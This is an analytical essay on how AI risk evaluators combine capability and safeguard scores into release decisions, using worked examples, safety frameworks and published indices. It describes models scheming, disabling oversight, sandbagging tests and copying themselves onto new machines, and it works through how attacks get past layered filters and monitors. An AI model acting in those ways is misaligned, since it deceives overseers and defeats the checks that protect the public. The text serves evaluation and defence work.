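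Under the definition of scheming ability, a model with a goal and a strong incentive must recognise that people with opposing goals oversee it. It must also think of and carry out at least one of three responses: playing along for the time being, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing those people's goals. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on recognition and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three responses. Because the model needs only its best response, its combined score under the definition is min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6. Its lowest score is 0.1 and its mean is 0.4, so with a cut-off of 0.5, an evaluator using either one would clear a model that meets the definition.

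According to Balesni and colleagues, most tests of dangerous abilities follow four steps. Evaluators draw a graph of the relevant abilities and how they depend on one another, choose tasks that measure them, estimate the model's chance of solving each task, and combine those chances into one probability. Evaluators rarely draw the graph or assign the probabilities explicitly, so the combination rule exists only in their judgement and outsiders cannot check it.

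The argument can also be circular. A low score is evidence of inability only if the model did not underperform on purpose. Developers can try to rule that out by showing that the model cannot reason about scheming or detect oversight, and so cannot sandbag. But Balesni and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't work when the test measures those same abilities. Developers then need other evidence, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning or training it on examples of good performance before retesting it.

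In 2024, leading systems were described as close to acquiring the reasoning needed for scheming, but only in a form that people could easily oversee. Later evidence has made it harder to argue that models are unable to scheme. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research found that low precursor scores did not reliably rule out scheming. A developer who can no longer show that a model is unable to scheme has to rely on safeguards, which need a different rule for combining scores.

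### Comparisons, bottlenecks and simulations

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that its member companies use, often in order of increasing effort.

A relative assessment compares a new model with an earlier one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores no higher on any required ability, no sensible rule would rank it as more dangerous, so the developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the minimum. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that scores "consistently lower" on biology benchmarks, which fits this strict test. But it also accepts evidence that a model is "broadly less performant", which is closer to comparing averages, and a model with a lower average can still be more dangerous.

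Suppose a developer cleared Model A, which scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three abilities, because the 0.2 was for autonomous action. A new model scores 0.5 on all three. It is broadly less capable than Model A, with lower scores on two abilities and a mean of 0.5 instead of 0.667, but it meets the 0.5 cut-off on every component, which Model A did not. If a model was cleared because of one weakness, developers who compare a new model with it have to check whether the new model shares that weakness.

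A bottleneck assessment clears a model that lacks any one necessary ability. This applies the conjunctive rule, so it needs the statistical correction for several possible shortfalls. The rule for combining abilities is explicit, but evaluators rely heavily on judgement to set the required levels. For weapons threats, some developers use human expertise as the reference and conclude that the bottleneck remains if a novice using the model still performs well below an expert. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when the novice performs near expert level.

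Experts can also choose the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model unable to come up with new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models that would each have passed as safe alone, one good at ideas and the other at implementation.

A threat simulation tests a large part of the scenario from start to finish. Evaluators might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed. The result reflects how the abilities work together, so evaluators don't have to choose a rule for combining scores on the steps the simulation covers. The simulation can also help them set cut-offs for bottleneck tests by showing which scores go with success on the whole task.

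Simulations leave out part of what a real attacker would have to do, because the organisers supply the goal, the laboratory and the materials. The Frontier Model Forum reports that there is no agreed way to convert the results into real-world risk. It also suggests running the studies periodically for the whole field instead of for every release, because they are so expensive.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a real example of a limiting component. AISI's RepliBench measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself onto new computers. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. If the stages were averaged, early success would raise the models' scores even if they could never finish. Newer models may no longer have this weakness.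 AISI also cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try.

### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assigns models to zones instead of giving them one score. A red line marks an intolerable outcome. A yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one and serves as an early warning. Each zone has its own response:

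- green: routine deployment with continuous monitoring;
- yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment;
- red: suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

The lab draws its lines by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. These are close to opportunity, motive and means. The lab looks for specific combinations of the three that would allow a threat to materialise, so a capability score alone cannot show that a model has crossed a line.

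The lab tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and several reasoning models were in it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

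The zones make sense only if evaluators keep the risk areas separate. Suppose they scored green as 0, yellow as 1 and red as 2, and a model was green in five areas and red in one. Its average would be 0.33, closer to green than to yellow, although the red result alone requires suspension. If each area triggers its own response, the strictest response applies to the model, so a red result in any area is enough to suspend it.

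The same profile can also justify different decisions, depending on how the developer releases the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the red and yellow lines to models whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safety training. The framework therefore calls for concern at lower capability scores than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It also adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience.

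### Published indices

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that contributed to both frameworks, also runs a monitoring platform. Its Risk Index combines a model's capability score with its safety score, giving a separate result for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. An average across the four areas could have shown a general improvement and hidden the stagnation.

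Within each area, however, combining capability and safety could give similar indices to a very capable model with strong safeguards and a less capable one with weak safeguards. The difference matters for the decision because the first model becomes much more dangerous than the second if somebody gets around the safeguards. The platform also identifies models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. That comparison doesn't require deciding how much safety offsets a given amount of capability, but it leaves many pairs of models unranked.

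Other rankings use averages. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a public dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranks models by their average score on a set of tests. The dashboard's Risk Index covers six tests of high-risk behaviour, and higher scores are worse. Suppose one model scores 10 on five of these tests and 70 on the sixth, while another scores 25 on all six. The first has the better average, 20 against 25. If the sixth behaviour could cause serious harm by itself, the ranking would show the more dangerous model as safer.

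Real results show a similar pattern. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, compares 14 models on nine kinds of frontier risk, with higher scores meaning safer. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score but the worst on manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but had the best score in another category. The overall scores spanned only about 13 percentage points, so small changes in the weights could plausibly reorder some of the models.

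The table summarises how these approaches treat the components.

| Approach | How the components combine | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case of Balesni and colleagues | One low factor is enough to clear the model | Whether the tests cover every relevant ability |
| Relative assessment | Comparison with an earlier model | Whether the earlier model was safe, and why |
| Bottleneck assessment | All abilities required | Which abilities are necessary, and at what level |
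| Threat simulation | The whole task is the test | How far the result applies outside the simulation |
| Zones of Shanghai AI Lab | Separate zone for each risk area | Where to draw each line |
| Dashboard of CAIS | Average | Which tests to include |

### From a verdict to an action

Company safety frameworks are supposed to connect these results to decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve such frameworks and finds that they share capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes the assessments as checking whether a model has *any* of the listed capabilities, so reaching the threshold for one threat is enough, even when the analysis of that threat requires several abilities together.

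A threshold doesn't always determine what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found that vague commitments made the companies' decisions hard to predict. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies can also change their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause when their models come close to red lines. The same profile, combined by the same rule, could therefore have led to a pause under an earlier policy and a release under a later one.

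### The cost of each kind of error

A decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to include models they are unsure about in further testing, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running extra tests.

Let p be the probability that a model meets the conditions for harm. Suppose that a false clearance costs R times as much as a false alarm, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Clearing the model has an expected cost of p × R, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

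p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (R + 1)

| Cost of a false clearance, relative to a false alarm | Restrict if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

If clearing a dangerous model would be 20 times as harmful as restricting a safe one, a developer should restrict any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous, even if it is probably safe. This ratio is a value judgement that tests cannot determine. It is likely to be higher for open-weight models, because the developer cannot correct a false clearance after release.

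The calculation also shows why a yellow zone is useful. Closer monitoring might be only a tenth as burdensome as a full restriction. If monitoring were enough to prevent the harm, a missed danger would be 200 times as bad as unnecessary monitoring, so monitoring would be worthwhile when the probability of danger was above about 0.5 per cent.

To apply the rule to Models A and B, evaluators need a probability of danger for each. Suppose that the threat requires a true score of at least 0.5 on all three abilities, that each test has a standard error of 0.05 with independent errors, and that evaluators had no prior reason to expect one level of ability over another. Model B scored 0.6 on each test, two standard errors above the cut-off. Each true score therefore has a 97.7 per cent chance of reaching the cut-off, and the chance that all three do is about 93 per cent. With a ratio of 20, evaluators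 applying the rule would restrict Model B.

Model A's reading of 0.2 on autonomous action is six standard errors below the cut-off. Random error alone leaves only about one chance in a billion that its true score is high enough, so A appears safe to release. But random error is the least of the evaluators' worries here. They might also believe that there is a 3 per cent chance that poor elicitation has hidden the ability, and a separate 3 per cent chance that A could copy the weights by a route that doesn't need it. If the two are independent, the probability of danger is

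1 − (0.97 × 0.97) ≈ 5.9 per cent

This probability is above 4.8 per cent, so A should be restricted too. With only one of these doubts, the probability would be 3 per cent and the developer could release A on its own servers. At a ratio of 100, which might suit an open-weight release, the same 3 per cent would be too high. Evaluators cannot tell from the profile of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 which of these cases applies.

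The verdict on Model B also depends on how much of each ability the threat requires, which the profile does not show. If the threat required 0.7 on each ability rather than 0.5, the chance that B met all three requirements would fall from 93 per cent to about 1 in 85,000. Evaluators who were unsure which level was right would need to be about 95 per cent confident in the higher one before clearing B. To reach that confidence, they would need better evidence about the threat, not more tests of the model.

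### Why safeguards reverse the reading

A weak ability can protect people, because the model may need that ability to cause harm, but a weak safeguard puts them at risk. An attacker who can reach a model through several channels will look for the least protected one, so the lowest safeguard score shows how exposed the model is.

Suppose a company offers a model through a chat window and a file-upload service. In the chat window, a filter checks each request and misses 10 per cent of harmful ones. A monitor then checks the answer and misses 20 per cent of the harmful content that reaches it. An attack has to get past both, so it succeeds 2 per cent of the time. The upload service has only the filter, so attacks there succeed 10 per cent of the time.

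If nine tenths of harmful requests in the company's tests go through the chat window, the average failure rate is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 per cent

An attacker who knows about the upload service has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding per attempt, and about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the company halves the monitor's miss rate, the average falls to 1.9 per cent, but the attacker's chances stay the same.

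Layers within one channel differ from alternative channels because an attack has to defeat every layer. As with the necessary steps of a threat, multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, or if the second rate covers only attacks that got past the first layer, as in this example. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the second layer adds no protection. Evaluators therefore have to combine the layers within each channel before looking for the channel with the highest failure rate.

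Balesni and colleagues propose a process for finding the worst case directly. A blue team describes a system's safeguards, and a red team proposes ways a scheming model could defeat them. A judge decides whether each proposed attack is fair and serious enough to matter. If tests show that even one attack works, the blue team has to strengthen the safeguards, however many other attacks failed. The process continues until the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. It is reliable only if the red team is better at defeating safeguards than the model is.

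Some scoring systems use a compromise between the average and the minimum. HiveTrace, which ranks software filters for AI models, uses the harmonic mean so that easy test sets don't hide a poor result. It overstates the effect when it says that the weakest set defines the score. A filter that scores 0.95 on four sets and 0.5 on a fifth has a harmonic mean of 0.81, which is lower than its arithmetic mean of 0.86 but far above 0.5.

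The same ranking takes the harmonic mean of two other figures: the share of harmful content that a filter catches and the share of safe content that it lets through. A filter that catches half the harmful content and passes all the safe content scores 0.67, as does one that catches all the harmful content but blocks half the safe content. If missing a piece of harmful content is 20 times as bad as blocking a piece of safe content, and the two kinds of content are equally common, the first filter's errors are 20 times as bad overall as the second's. The choice of formula looks technical, but it includes a judgement that the two kinds of error are equally serious.

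### A format for reporting the decision

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by reporting what went into a verdict along with the verdict, separately for each threat, since different threats need different components. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly warns against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula.

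The report on Model A and the weight-copying threat might begin with the components. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent intervals for random error.

| Component | Score | Range | Required | Margin | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.4 | Not needed |
| Deception | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.4 | Not needed |
| Autonomous action (limiting) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | Ready-made software, untested |

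It would then give the verdict under several rules.

| Rule | Result | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 0.62 | 0.667 | Yes |
| Every score at least 0.5 | Autonomous action falls short | No |
| Any score at least 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Probability of danger above 4.8%, with one 3% doubt | 3% | No |
| Probability of danger above 4.8%, with two 3% doubts | 5.9% | Yes |

Counting these verdicts as votes would be a mistake because it gives weight to rules that don't fit the threat. For example, the threat requires all three abilities, but one rule treats any score of 0.8 as enough. The tables are useful because they show what the disagreement depends on. The obvious next step here is to test whether Model A can use the ready-made software, because that result could change the decision, while another test of deception could not.

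The format has drawbacks. A developer with ten threats and four components for each would have to fill in 40 rows, and experts may not agree on the required levels. Some entries, such as the 3 per cent for poor elicitation, are little more than guesses, but leaving them out would amount to assuming they are zero. An attacker could also learn from the named limiting component what kind of help the model needs, so a developer might have to give some details only to regulators or outside reviewers.

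A single number takes less work to produce and is much easier to track from one model to the next. It can also be harder to misuse in one way, because a company that publishes five verdicts can quote the most convenient one. Developers can reduce that risk by stating the deciding rule, the required levels and the cost ratio before they see the results.
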